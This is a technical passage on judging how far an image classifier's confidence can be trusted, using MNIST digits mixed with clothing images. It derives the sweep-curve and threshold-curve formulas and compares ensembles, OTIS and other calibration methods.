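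As more networks are added, the ensemble's confidence settles at a limit that can be well above 0.1. If 60% of all the networks that training could produce give the handbag 0.95 for "0", and the rest give most of their probability to other digits, the limit is about 0.57. Going from 5 members to 50 only brings the confidence closer to that limit. Networks seem most likely to agree on garments that resemble a digit. Trousers, for instance, look rather like a thick 1, and several networks could easily make the same mistake.

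Ensemble members also have to be different enough to disagree. BatchEnsemble uses fewer computing resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 and concludes that BatchEnsemble's uncertainty is closer to a single network's than to a true ensemble's. Separately trained networks were the most accurate and best calibrated, and they distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images most clearly.

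Raina and Schmah trained Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight, and averaged the probabilities of 500 networks drawn from those ranges. With 500 training digits, the entropy of the averaged probabilities separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.83. A single ordinary network scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. With 5,000 digits the figures were 0.94 and 0.79. The averaging probably contributed to the gap, but some of it may come from the Bayesian training, since the two kinds of network also differed in accuracy. The number of training digits also matters a great deal, so it should be reported with the three measurements.

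An ensemble can still be too confident when its members disagree. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, the deep ensemble that was overconfident on Omniglot did even worse on KMNIST, with a Brier score of 0.61 despite an AUROC of 0.98.

The experimenter can easily measure disagreement from the saved probabilities by subtracting the ensemble's mean confidence on clothing from the individual members' mean confidence on the same images. If the members average 0.65 and the ensemble averages 0.45, disagreement accounts for the difference of 0.20. If the ensemble averages 0.64, the members nearly always agree, and averaging has lowered confidence very little. The same subtraction on digits should give a value close to zero. These measurements would be a useful check on the published mixing test, in which the ensembles' lines lay above the single network's.

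### How newer methods do

Tang and colleagues' method, OTIS, replaces noise with images that fall between digits. It compresses each training digit into 256 numbers, then uses optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with the least total movement, to divide the compressed space into cells, one for each training digit. It keeps the 10% of borders where the digits on either side differ most in direction, blends points across those borders, and turns the blends back into images. These ambiguous images make up half of each training batch, and the loss on them favours equal probabilities.

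Tang and colleagues compared OTIS with several older methods on LeNet. CCUs trains on noise and also uses a model of which inputs are likely. CCUd does the same but replaces the noise with a large collection of photographs. The last column of the table gives the share of clothing images that the classifier labels with confidence above a cut-off that 95% of digit images pass.

| Method | Error on digits | Mean confidence on digits | Mean confidence on clothing | Mean confidence on letters | Clothing above the cut-off |
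|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.67% | 0.995 | 0.588 | 0.822 | 1.44% |
| CEDA | 0.82% | 0.993 | 0.556 | 0.824 | 1.56% |
| ACET | 0.72% | 0.993 | 0.408 | 0.791 | 0.48% |
| CCUs | 1.28% | 0.984 | 0.321 | 0.783 | 6.78% |
| CCUd | 0.61% | 0.992 | 0.349 | 0.807 | 0.26% |
| OTIS | 1.00% | 0.990 | 0.201 | 0.500 | 0.36% |

OTIS has the lowest mean confidence on clothing and is the only method here that greatly lowers confidence on letters. On MNIST it makes 100 mistakes, compared with 67 for ordinary training, although Tang and colleagues say it does not sacrifice accuracy. CCUd lowers confidence on clothing without that increase in mistakes. However, its training photographs cover so many subjects that they probably include some clothing, which would make clothing an easier test for it.

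CEDA and ACET perform much worse here than in the original study. CEDA's mean confidence on clothing is 0.556 instead of 0.373, and ACET's is 0.408 instead of 0.239. Both studies used LeNet on the same two datasets, and sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, so the difference must come from details of the training. A published figure is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the network used in the mixing test.

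Another current approach, *evidential deep learning*, changes how the network produces its probabilities. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each digit, which cannot be negative, and the standard version calculates

probability of a digit = (evidence for it + 1) / (total evidence + 10)

With no evidence, every digit gets a probability of 0.1. If the network assigns 3 units of evidence to one digit and none to the others, its confidence in that digit is 4/13, or 0.31, and 90 units would give 0.91. Weak evidence therefore leads to low confidence, which a softmax cannot guarantee, but the network still has to learn to assign little evidence to an image of a handbag.

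*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested several evidential networks on digits and clothing. It ranked images by confidence and scored the ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The evidential methods scored between 0.981 and 0.993, compared with 0.966 for dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off.

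These scores describe only the order of the confidences, so they cannot supply the third number for the mixing test. In Tang and colleagues' results, ordinary training and OTIS have nearly the same AUROC on clothing, 0.993 and 0.998, but their mean confidences are 0.588 and 0.201. The ordinary network gives almost every garment a lower confidence than almost every digit, but its confidence on garments is still far too high.

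### The histogram behind the mean

Mean confidence has the opposite weakness, because very different sets of confidences can share a mean. Suppose one network gives every garment a confidence of 0.55, and another gives half the garments 0.99 and the rest 0.11. Both means are 0.55, so if the networks do equally well on digits, their sweep curves are identical. Someone who trusts only predictions above 0.9 would reject all the clothing with the first network and accept half of it with the second.

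Real networks show a milder form of the same problem. In Tang and colleagues' table, CCUs has a much lower mean confidence on clothing than ordinary training (0.321 against 0.588), yet nearly five times as much clothing exceeds its cut-off. CCUs may be very confident on a small group of garments, or its lower confidence on digits may have reduced the cut-off, which depends on the digits. Histograms of confidence on both datasets, unlike the averages, would show which explanation is right.

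The two ordinary LeNets differ in a similar way. Their mean confidences on clothing are fairly close, at 0.654 and 0.588, but 12.1% of clothing images exceed the cut-off for Hein and colleagues' network and only 1.4% do for Tang and colleagues'. On letters, OTIS lowers mean confidence from 0.822 to 0.500, but the share above the cut-off falls only from 22% to 15%, so much of the improvement is evidently on letters that were already below the cut-off.

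The experimenter should therefore draw one histogram for digits and one for clothing, with the same bins from 0.1 to 1. Narrower bins above 0.95 help, because most digits fall there. A logarithmic vertical axis also helps, because a bar of 100 clothing images with high confidence, out of 10,000, is almost invisible beside a bar of several thousand. Stating the shares of clothing images above 0.9 and 0.99 in the text is useful too.

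The digit histogram should show misread digits in a separate colour, because a network can give a wrong answer with as much confidence as a right one. In an example from *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), an ordinary network read a rotated 8 as a 6 with a confidence of 0.9995. The network will misread few ordinary test digits, so these bars will be small, but they show whether its confidence on misread digits differs from its confidence on clothing.

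Confidence on clothing images can also be broken down by the digit the network predicted. In *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, Tomani and Buettner (2020) plotted mean confidence on Fashion-MNIST for each predicted digit. The existing methods they compared were highly overconfident and biased towards a few digits. Their own method trains the network to spread probability evenly over the wrong classes and to match its confidence to its accuracy on perturbed digits. It was the only method in that plot with low confidence for every predicted digit.

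Grouping the clothing images by type of garment can then help explain a peak in the histogram. The test replaces the clothing labels with −1, but the experimenter can use the saved file positions to look up the originals. If most of the confidences above 0.9 belong to trousers that the network classifies as a 1, the mean for clothing depends heavily on one type of garment, and a different selection of clothes could give a very different mean.

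## Calculating the sweep before running it

The experimenter can draw the whole sweep curve from three measurements: mean confidence on digits, accuracy on digits, and mean confidence on clothing. The calculation assumes that the classifier stays fixed and that its output for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the test set. A deep ensemble counts as one classifier, with its own three measurements.

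### From three numbers to a line

Let c_D be the mean confidence on digits, a the accuracy on digits, and c_F the mean confidence on clothing. When a share π of the test set is clothing, the reweighting formulas give a mean confidence C and an accuracy A of

C(π) = (1 − π) × c_D + π × c_F

A(π) = (1 − π) × a

The first formula is the same as C(π) = c_D − π × (c_D − c_F), so every extra percentage point of clothing lowers mean confidence by the same amount. Setting C equal to the target confidence t and solving for π gives the share of clothing the test set needs:

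π(t) = (c_D − t) / (c_D − c_F)

The rest of the set, a fraction (t − c_F) / (c_D − c_F), is digits. The network classifies a fraction a of them correctly and gets every garment wrong, so

accuracy at t = a × (t − c_F) / (c_D − c_F)

Only t varies in this expression, so accuracy plotted against mean confidence is a straight line. It runs from confidence c_D and accuracy a, where the set is all digits, to confidence c_F and accuracy 0, where it is all clothing. In the earlier ten-image example, c_D was 0.881, c_F was 0.65 and a was 1. Lowering mean confidence to 0.8 would take a clothing share of (0.881 − 0.8) / (0.881 − 0.65), or 35%, and accuracy would then be 65%.

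The network behaves the same at every point on the graph, although the graph makes it look as though the network gets worse as its confidence falls. If it gives a certain 7 a confidence of 0.99 when the set is all digits, it gives that 7 the same 0.99 when nine-tenths of the set is clothing. Both averages fall only because the mix changes. For the same reason, a graph with 20 points provides no more evidence than the three measurements.

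### Targets a network cannot reach

The mean confidence of a mixture always lies between c_F and c_D, so adding clothing images cannot lower it below c_F. The ordinary LeNet of Hein and colleagues has a mean confidence of 0.654 on clothing, so its mean confidence on a mixture can fall to a target of 0.7 but not to 0.6.

For some networks, even a target of 0.8 is too low to reach. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) reports results for another LeNet with ordinary training on MNIST. Its accuracy on digits was 0.988, and its mean confidence was 0.992 on digits and 0.850 on clothing. For a target of 0.8, the formula gives a clothing share of 135%. A program that adds clothing until mean confidence drops to 0.8 would either run forever or stop at 100% clothing and report an accuracy of zero.

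The target also has to be below c_D. The same paper tests sampled Laplace, which draws random sets of weights around the trained ones and averages their predictions. It does very badly on MNIST, with an accuracy of 0.157 and a mean confidence of 0.593 on digits and 0.583 on clothing. Its mean confidence is already below 0.8 before any clothing is added, and it falls by only 0.01 between all digits and all clothing.

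The supply of images can also limit the range. Adding all 10,000 test garments to the 10,000 test digits lowers the mean confidence of Hein and colleagues' LeNet to 0.82, still just above a 0.8 target. Adding all 70,000 garments lowers it to 0.70. Lowering it further, toward 0.654, requires removing digits or calculating the result by reweighting.

### Working backwards to an unknown share

Statisticians use the same equation to estimate how common a class is in an unlabelled set, a problem called quantification. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, describe a technique known as adjusted count. A classifier flags some fraction of the items as positive. That fraction mixes correct flags and false alarms in proportions that depend on the unknown share, and solving for the share gives

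share = (fraction flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the two-class version back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) also describes a later variant that replaces the counts with average predicted probabilities. The formula for π(t) has the same structure as this variant but uses mean confidence instead of the average probability of one class.

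If the LeNet of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.9 on an unlabelled mixture of digits and clothing, the share of clothing would be about (0.991 − 0.9) / (0.991 − 0.654), or 27%. As Schumacher and colleagues explain, this kind of estimate assumes that the proportions of the classes have changed but the kinds of items within each class have not. The assumption holds in a sweep because the experimenter draws every garment from the same collection, but it can easily fail elsewhere. The same LeNet had a mean confidence of 0.821 on handwritten letters, so its mean confidence on a set of half digits and half letters would be 0.906. Anyone who mistook the letters for clothing would calculate a share of 25% instead of 50%.

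Adjusted count can also produce shares below 0% or above 100%, and Schumacher and colleagues recommend replacing these with 0% or 100%. That would be a mistake in a sweep, because a share of 135% shows that the target is out of reach.

Both formulas become unreliable when the denominator is small. Some versions of adjusted count avoid this by choosing the classifier cut-off that maximizes the difference between the two rates. A sweep based on mean confidence has no cut-off to adjust. For the LeNet of Hein and colleagues, c_D − c_F is 0.337, and an error of 0.002 in the mean confidence of the mixed set changes the calculated share by 0.6 percentage points. For the sampled Laplace method, where the difference is 0.01, the same error changes the share by 20 points.

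### Three networks at a mean confidence of 0.8

Hein and colleagues also measured CEDA and ACET, the two methods that train a network to be unsure about noise. The upper half of this table gives the formulas' results at a target of 0.8, and the lower half gives them at a fixed share of 50%.

| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clothing needed for a mean confidence of 0.8 | 57% | 30% | 25% |
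| Accuracy at that share | 43% | 69% | 75% |
| Mean confidence with 50% clothing | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy with 50% clothing | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

At equal confidence, ACET's apparent 32-point advantage in accuracy over ordinary training comes entirely from the number of digits left in each test set. Out of 10,000 images, the ordinary network's set contains 4,332 digits and ACET's contains 7,510. The ordinary network has the lower error on digits, 0.51% against 0.66%. On ACET's mixture it would score 74.7%, slightly above ACET's own 74.6%.

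The size of the difference also depends on the target. At a target mean confidence of 0.95, the two networks score 87% and 95%, while at 0.7 the same networks score 14% and 61%. A statement such as "ACET is 32 points more accurate" therefore means little without the target, and is easy to misunderstand even with it.

With 50% clothing, the three networks are tested on the same images and their accuracies are nearly identical. Accuracy at a fixed share is (1 − π) × a, so it doesn't depend on how a network treats clothing. The networks differ in mean confidence. Someone who trusted the ordinary network's confidence would expect about 82 correct answers in every 100 and get 50. With ACET they would expect 61.

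It is better to compare networks at a fixed share of clothing, because the images are the same and the experimenter can compare the networks' confidences one image at a time. Comparing them at equal confidence, as in the upper half of the table, is fair for a narrower purpose, such as monitoring a classifier's mean confidence and investigating when it drops below 0.8. Someone doing this would notice the clothing once it made up 25% of the images with ACET, but only at 57% with ordinary training.

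The ensembles' higher lines in the graph by Schut and colleagues have the same problem, assuming that its horizontal axis shows mean confidence. Suppose a single network and an ensemble both have an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.99 on digits, but on clothing the network's mean confidence is 0.65 and the ensemble's is 0.45. At a target mean confidence of 0.8, the network's accuracy is 44% and the ensemble's is 64%, although they are equally good at classifying digits. When half the images are clothing, both have an accuracy of 49.5%, and mean confidence is 0.82 for the network and 0.72 for the ensemble.

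Better digit classification may explain some of the published advantage, but not much. If a single network gets 98.5% of digits right, an ensemble that made no mistakes would raise the line by a factor of only 1/0.985, which is less than one percentage point at a height of 44%.

### When a higher line is not better

A network can raise its line by being less confident on clothing, which is the intended improvement. According to the formula, it can also raise its line by being less confident on digits, because its mean confidence then starts closer to the target and reaches it with less clothing mixed in.

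*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) gives figures that show both effects for an ordinary LeNet trained on MNIST and several modified versions. Temperature scaling divides all ten raw scores by one number, chosen on labelled validation images. The three Laplace methods replace the single set of weights with a range of plausible weights around it and average over that range. One does this only for the last layer, another treats all weights as independent (diagonal), and the third allows for some dependence between weights (Kronecker-factored). The last column is calculated from the two mean confidences using the sweep formula.

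| Version | Mean confidence on digits | Mean confidence on clothing | AUROC on clothing | Share of digits at a target of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.992 | 0.663 | 0.974 | 42% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.995 | 0.752 | 0.971 | 20% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.984 | 0.560 | 0.982 | 57% |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.845 | 0.425 | 0.963 | 89% |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.929 | 0.399 | 0.986 | 76% |

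If each version misclassifies only a few digits, its accuracy at the target is slightly below the figure in the last column, and diagonal Laplace has the highest accuracy of the five. It ranks first because its mean confidence on digits is only 0.845, so a set needs just 11% clothing to reach the target. But it is the worst of the five at separating digits from clothing, and it is less confident on digits and more confident on clothing than the Kronecker-factored version.

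The lines for the two versions also cross, at a mean confidence of about 0.52. Below that point the Kronecker-factored version scores higher, so the ranking of two networks can depend on which target the experimenter picks.

Temperature scaling shows the problem even more clearly. It divides all ten scores by the same positive number, so the largest score stays the largest and the network's answers don't change. But scaling raised the network's mean confidence on clothing from 0.663 to 0.752. At a target of 0.8, accuracy would fall from roughly 42% to 20% even though the answers are the same. The lower line does reflect a real fault, greater overconfidence on clothing, but readers could easily mistake the fall in accuracy for a loss of skill at classifying digits.

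Confidence cannot fall below 0.1, so c_F is at least 0.1. For a network with the ordinary LeNet's results on digits (mean confidence 0.991, accuracy 99.49%), the highest possible accuracy at a target of 0.8 is therefore 78%. ACET's 75% is close to that limit. A score well above 78% would suggest that the network is underconfident on digits.

### Sampling error

Suppose the experimenter builds a set of 10,000 images by choosing each one at random, with a 57% chance of clothing. Accuracy near 43% then has a standard error of

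√(0.43 × 0.57 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point, and about 95% of such sets would give an accuracy within one point of the true value.

Nearly all of this error comes from random variation in the number of digits. If the experimenter fixes the counts at 4,332 digits and 5,668 garments, accuracy varies only with which digits are drawn, and the standard error drops to about 0.05 points. Reweighting has the same benefit.

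That smaller figure applies to a share chosen in advance. If the experimenter chooses a target confidence instead, the share depends on the measured c_F, which has sampling error. For the ordinary LeNet, raising c_F by 0.001 lowers accuracy at the 0.8 target by 0.17 points. If confidence on clothing has a standard deviation of 0.2, then c_F has a standard error of 0.002 on 10,000 garments, which adds about 0.3 points of error. Half a point is therefore a reasonable allowance for accuracy at a target confidence, but it is too cautious for accuracy at a fixed share.

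### Why the test needs several training runs

A standard error of half a point describes how much the result would change with new test images and the same network. It doesn't cover the change from retraining the network, which can be far larger and which more test images would not reduce. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, the ordinary LeNet's mean confidence had a standard deviation of 0.002 on digits and 0.035 on clothing. If Hein and colleagues' networks varied as much, one with a mean confidence on clothing 0.035 above their reported figure would score 37% at a target of 0.8, and one 0.035 below it would score 48%.

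Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a similar contrast between familiar and shifted images. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, mostly due to chance in which 10,000 images made up the test set. Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy on images of that kind varied by only about 0.03 points.

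The differences between networks were real on shifted images. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists largely of sketch-like pictures of the same classes. Accuracy on the ordinary images explained less than 1% of the variation on any of the shifted sets. These results concern accuracy on images that have a right answer, so they don't directly predict how confidence on clothing varies. They do suggest that ten digit networks with nearly identical accuracy on MNIST could differ a good deal on clothing, and that choosing the one most accurate on digits would not determine how it behaves on clothing.

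Even tiny changes can produce a substantially different network. When Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 epochs, the new network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. Retraining with the same seed on slightly different software may therefore not give the same line, so an experimenter who wants to reproduce a particular sweep should keep the trained weights.

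The repeated runs need to include the training, because repeating the test on the same trained weights doesn't show how a newly trained network would behave. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, the ordinary MNIST network's mean confidence on clothing has a standard deviation of 0.0 percentage points over ten trials, probably because every trial used the same trained weights.

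The average of c_F over ten separately trained networks has a standard error of 0.011, given a standard deviation of 0.035. For the ordinary LeNet, this error makes the accuracy at the 0.8 target uncertain by nearly two percentage points, about four times the sampling error from 10,000 test images.

How the experimenter averages the runs also matters. Suppose two networks both have an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.99 on digits, but their mean confidences on clothing are 0.65 and 0.75. At a target mean confidence of 0.75, the first has an accuracy of 29% and the second 0%, for an average of about 15%. Just below 0.75, the second network has no result because its mean confidence never falls that low. If the program averages only the remaining results, the average jumps to 29%, and accuracy seems to double as the share of clothing goes up. Averaging the two networks at each share of clothing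 avoids this, because every network has a result at every share from 0 to 100%.

### What bends the line

The sweep curve stops being straight if any of the three numbers changes with the share of clothing. Batch normalisation left in training mode can cause this. For example, if clothing in the batch reduced accuracy on digits from 99% to 90% at a clothing share of 50%, accuracy on the whole set would be 45% instead of 49.5%. A network that keeps adapting to its test images can have the same effect.

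Batch effects also make the sampling error harder to calculate, because the predictions within a batch are no longer independent. Nado and colleagues expect the effect to be modest when batches are small compared with the test set, but they conjecture that in the worst case precision depends on the number of batches rather than the number of images. In that case, 10,000 images in batches of 500 would count as 20 observations.

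If the experimenter recalibrates the network once, before the sweep, the result is another straight line with different endpoints, as in the temperature-scaling example. If they recalibrate at every share, c_D and c_F change each time, so each point belongs to a different line.

In an extreme case, the experimenter could choose a new temperature at each share so that mean confidence matches accuracy on the mixed set. If half the images were clothing and accuracy on digits were 0.99, they would set mean confidence to 0.495. Every network would then produce the same diagonal line, down to an accuracy of 0.1, and the graph would no longer show anything about a network's confidence on clothing. This adjustment also requires the correct labels for the mixed set, which someone using the classifier would not have.

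A simple check for batch effects is to shuffle all 10,000 test digits together with all 10,000 test clothing images, run the network on the mixture, and compare the results with the values calculated for a 50% share. The images are the same ones used for the three measurements, so there is no sampling error, and the results should match the calculated values except for rounding. For the ordinary LeNet, mean confidence should be 0.8225 and accuracy 0.49745.

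Agreement doesn't rule out every mistake. If the program compares predictions with the original clothing labels and marks a tenth of the garments correct by accident, the line is still straight, but it ends at an accuracy of 10% instead of zero. The ordinary LeNet would appear to score 49% instead of 43% at a target of 0.8. The easiest way to catch this error is to run the scoring program on clothing alone, where accuracy should be exactly zero.

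## Choosing between average confidence and a confidence cut-off

Two different graphs are called "accuracy versus confidence". For the sweep curve, the experimenter varies the share of clothing images, scores every image, and plots accuracy against the mean confidence of the whole set. For the *threshold curve*, the experimenter keeps the share fixed, discards every image with a confidence below a chosen cut-off, τ, and plots accuracy on the remaining images against τ.

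The ten images in the first section give a small threshold curve. With no cut-off, the network is right on 7 of 10. A cut-off of 0.5 removes the ankle boot and raises accuracy to 7 out of 9, or 78%. A cut-off of 0.6 also removes the bag, which raises accuracy to 7 out of 8, or 88%. At 0.9, accuracy drops to 5 out of 6, or 83%, because two correctly classified digits are removed while the trousers remain. At 0.95, only five digits remain, all classified correctly. A threshold curve usually rises, but it can dip wherever the network is more confident about a garment than about some digits.

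### Digits mixed with letters

Schut and colleagues modelled their test on a threshold curve by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and tested it on MNIST's test digits together with NotMNIST, a collection of same-sized images of letters.

They compared deep ensembles with *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, here a tenth of them after each hidden layer. Programs normally turn it off for testing, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network several times with different units missing, and averages the probabilities. As *SECURE-AI* (2026) points out, this requires no retraining if the network already uses dropout, whereas an ensemble of ten needs ten training runs.

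The researchers first looked at entropy, which they calculated for each image from its ten averaged probabilities:

entropy = −(sum over the ten digits of p × ln p)

Entropy is 0 when one digit has all the probability and 2.30 when all ten are equally likely. On MNIST digits, both methods had low entropy, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as the researchers added networks. Monte Carlo dropout's entropy rose much more slowly as they added passes, and its histogram kept a peak near zero, so it was almost certain about some of the letters.

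Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high confidence cut-offs, because letters it classified with high confidence stayed in the set. The deep ensembles did much better.

The likely reason is that every dropout pass uses the same trained weights. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Durasov and colleagues, which attributes the method's weaker results to high correlation between its predictions. Averaging such similar predictions lowers confidence less than averaging those of an ensemble.

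Deep ensembles can fail in the same way. In the letter experiment, the networks agreed most on the letter I and on some versions of J, which look like a handwritten 1.

Ensembles can be overconfident on other tasks too. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict the results of simulated crashes. Nine of the ten had about half the error of a network trained with dropout, but the ensemble's uncertainty bands were severely overconfident. Those networks predict quantities instead of classes, so the result may not carry over to digits, but it shows that accurate networks can still give poor uncertainty estimates.

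### How the threshold curve depends on the share

If every answer on clothing counts as wrong, then

accuracy at τ = (1 − π) × P_D(correct and confidence ≥ τ) / [(1 − π) × P_D(confidence ≥ τ) + π × P_F(confidence ≥ τ)]

P_D is the fraction of digits that meet the condition in brackets, and P_F is the fraction of clothing images that do. The numerator is the share of all images that pass the cut-off and are classified correctly, and the denominator is the share that pass. At τ = 0.1 every image passes, and the formula reduces to the accuracy on the whole set, (1 − π) × a.

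The sweep curve can be calculated from the three averages, but the threshold curve requires the full distribution of confidence on digits and on clothing, which the saved probabilities provide.

The table shows a hypothetical network with a confidence cut-off of 0.9. Each test set has 10,000 images. 97% of digits and 10% of clothing images pass the cut-off, and 96.8% of all digits both pass and are classified correctly.

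| Share of clothing | Digits that pass | Clothing images that pass | Accuracy at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,730 | 100 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 4,850 | 500 | 90.5% |
| 90% | 970 | 900 | 51.8% |

The network and the cut-off are the same in every row, so "accuracy is 90% above a confidence of 0.9" is incomplete without the share of clothing images. Two published threshold curves are likewise comparable only if their shares match. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) ran one method on only half of each test set because it required so much computation. They kept the ratio of digits to letters the same so that they could plot its curve on the same graph as the others.

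The share of unfamiliar images can even change which method looks best. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested photograph classifiers on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. They compared ordinary confidence with several other scores, including *energy*, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. For one of their networks, energy was slightly better than ordinary confidence at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones (AUROC 0.921 against 0.910). But it was much worse at separating the network's mistakes on familiar images from its correct answers (0.821 against 0.904).

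Confidence was the better score when most errors were on familiar images. As the share of unfamiliar images grew, energy became the better score for images very unlike the training data, such as textures and noise, but never for images of related objects. In a digit test, clothing soon accounts for most of the errors. In an evenly mixed set of 10,000 images, a network that misclassifies 1% of digits makes about 50 mistakes on digits and 5,000 on clothing.

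*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) derives the best possible rule for accepting images from such a mixture. The rule accepts an image if a weighted sum of two quantities is low enough. The first is the chance that the classifier would be wrong if the image were familiar. The second is how much more common such an image is among unfamiliar data than among familiar data. The weights depend on the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar image. Confidence mainly estimates the first quantity, so a cut-off on confidence alone is the simplest rule but usually not the best.

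### When the two curves disagree

Two networks with identical sweep curves can let very different numbers of clothing images past a cut-off, as in the earlier histogram example. Suppose both give the same confidences to digits, but the first gives every clothing image a confidence of 0.5, and the second gives half of them 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

The table gives their threshold accuracies when half the images are clothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every digit that passes the threshold is classified correctly.

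| Cut-off | Digits that pass | First network's accuracy | Second network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 100% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 100% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

At a cut-off of 0.9, the first network accepts no clothing images, but the second accepts half of them, so its accuracy on the images it accepts is 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.5), or 66%. At 0.5, the first network accepts all the clothing images, and the second is more accurate. At 0.95, the two networks perform the same. Which network is better therefore depends on how confident an answer must be before someone acts on it.

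The same disagreement can occur with real networks. The earlier table of results from Tang and colleagues has enough figures to calculate one point on each curve. The last column below assumes equal numbers of digits and clothing images and, as before, that every digit that passes the cut-off is classified correctly.

| Training method | Sweep curve: accuracy at a mean confidence of 0.8 | Threshold curve: accuracy when 95% of digits pass |
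|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 98.5% |
| ACET | 67% | 99.5% |
| CCUs | 71% | 93.3% |
| CCUd | 70% | 99.7% |
| OTIS | 75% | 99.6% |

CCUs comes second on the sweep curve and last on the threshold curve. Someone who used the sweep curve to choose between CCUs and ordinary training would pick CCUs, which lets more clothing images past its cut-off. This conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption about digits, because even if every misread digit passed, accuracy would be about 98% for ordinary training and 92% for CCUs.

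### Coverage and risk

A classifier can easily achieve a high threshold accuracy by rejecting nearly every image, so the graph should also show *coverage*, the fraction of all images that pass the cut-off. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the images that pass. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on those images. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) gives these definitions and traces the idea of a classifier that may abstain back to Chow in 1970.

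Coverage is the denominator of the threshold formula, and selective risk is one minus the accuracy it gives. At a cut-off of 0.9, the first invented network in the previous example has a coverage of 48.5% and no errors, while the second has a coverage of 73.5% and a risk of 34%. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the *risk–coverage curve*.

A strict cut-off rejects few images when all of them are digits. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) applied a cut-off to an MNIST network, using each image's distance from the centre of its predicted class instead of confidence. Tightening the cut-off reduced the share of images classified from 100% to 92% and raised the ratio of correct to incorrect answers from 64:1 to 632:1.

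The best possible curve also depends on the share of clothing images. If a network rejected all the clothing before any digits and made no mistakes on digits, its accuracy at coverage κ would be (1 − π) / κ when κ is above 1 − π, and 1 otherwise. On an evenly mixed set, a network can score at most 50% if it rejects nothing, and it has to reject at least half the images to reach 100%.

A threshold curve can also improve misleadingly, and checking coverage reveals this. For example, the invented network from the table of shares might accept 99.5% of digits and 70% of clothing at a cut-off of 0.5, making its accuracy on an even mixture about 58%. Averaging each of its ten probabilities with 0.1 leaves its answers the same but lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.5. The altered network therefore accepts at 0.5 exactly the images that the original accepted at 0.9, and its accuracy at that cut-off is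 90.5%. The threshold curve rises by 32 points there, although the network is no better at telling clothing from digits. The risk–coverage curve does not change, because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

Conversely, a risk–coverage curve does not show whether the confidences are too high or too low. The altered network is badly underconfident on digits, and a user who applied a fixed cut-off of 0.9 would reject every image.

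### Two comparisons that changed with the dataset

He and colleagues added a fixed random function to the output of each network in a deep ensemble, which changes how the networks train. In theory, this makes an ensemble of very wide networks more cautious than an ordinary one. They trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and tested them on digits mixed with NotMNIST letters, counting every answer on a letter as wrong.

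At a cut-off of 0.6, the new ensembles' error was over 15% lower than that of any ordinary ensemble or other baseline. On digits alone, it was about 0.2% higher. Some of the gain may come from lower coverage, because the graph plots error against the cut-off. But the researchers applied temperature scaling to every ensemble, using held-out digits, which should remove crude differences like the one in the averaging example. The new ensembles were also much less certain about letters, as the entropy histograms show.

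When He and colleagues trained on the colour images of CIFAR-10 and mixed in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, they found no clear difference between the methods' curves. When they changed the scale of the numbers that the networks learn to output, the new ensembles again did better on the mixture, but slightly worse on CIFAR-10 alone. They see this as a general trade-off, in which more cautious predictions do better on unfamiliar images but worse on familiar ones.

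Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, found a similar pattern with a different method. Their network, DUQ, learns a central point for each class and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest one. This distance is not a probability and can't be plotted on the same τ axis as an ensemble's confidence, so they plotted accuracy against the proportion of images rejected, which is one minus coverage and works for any score.

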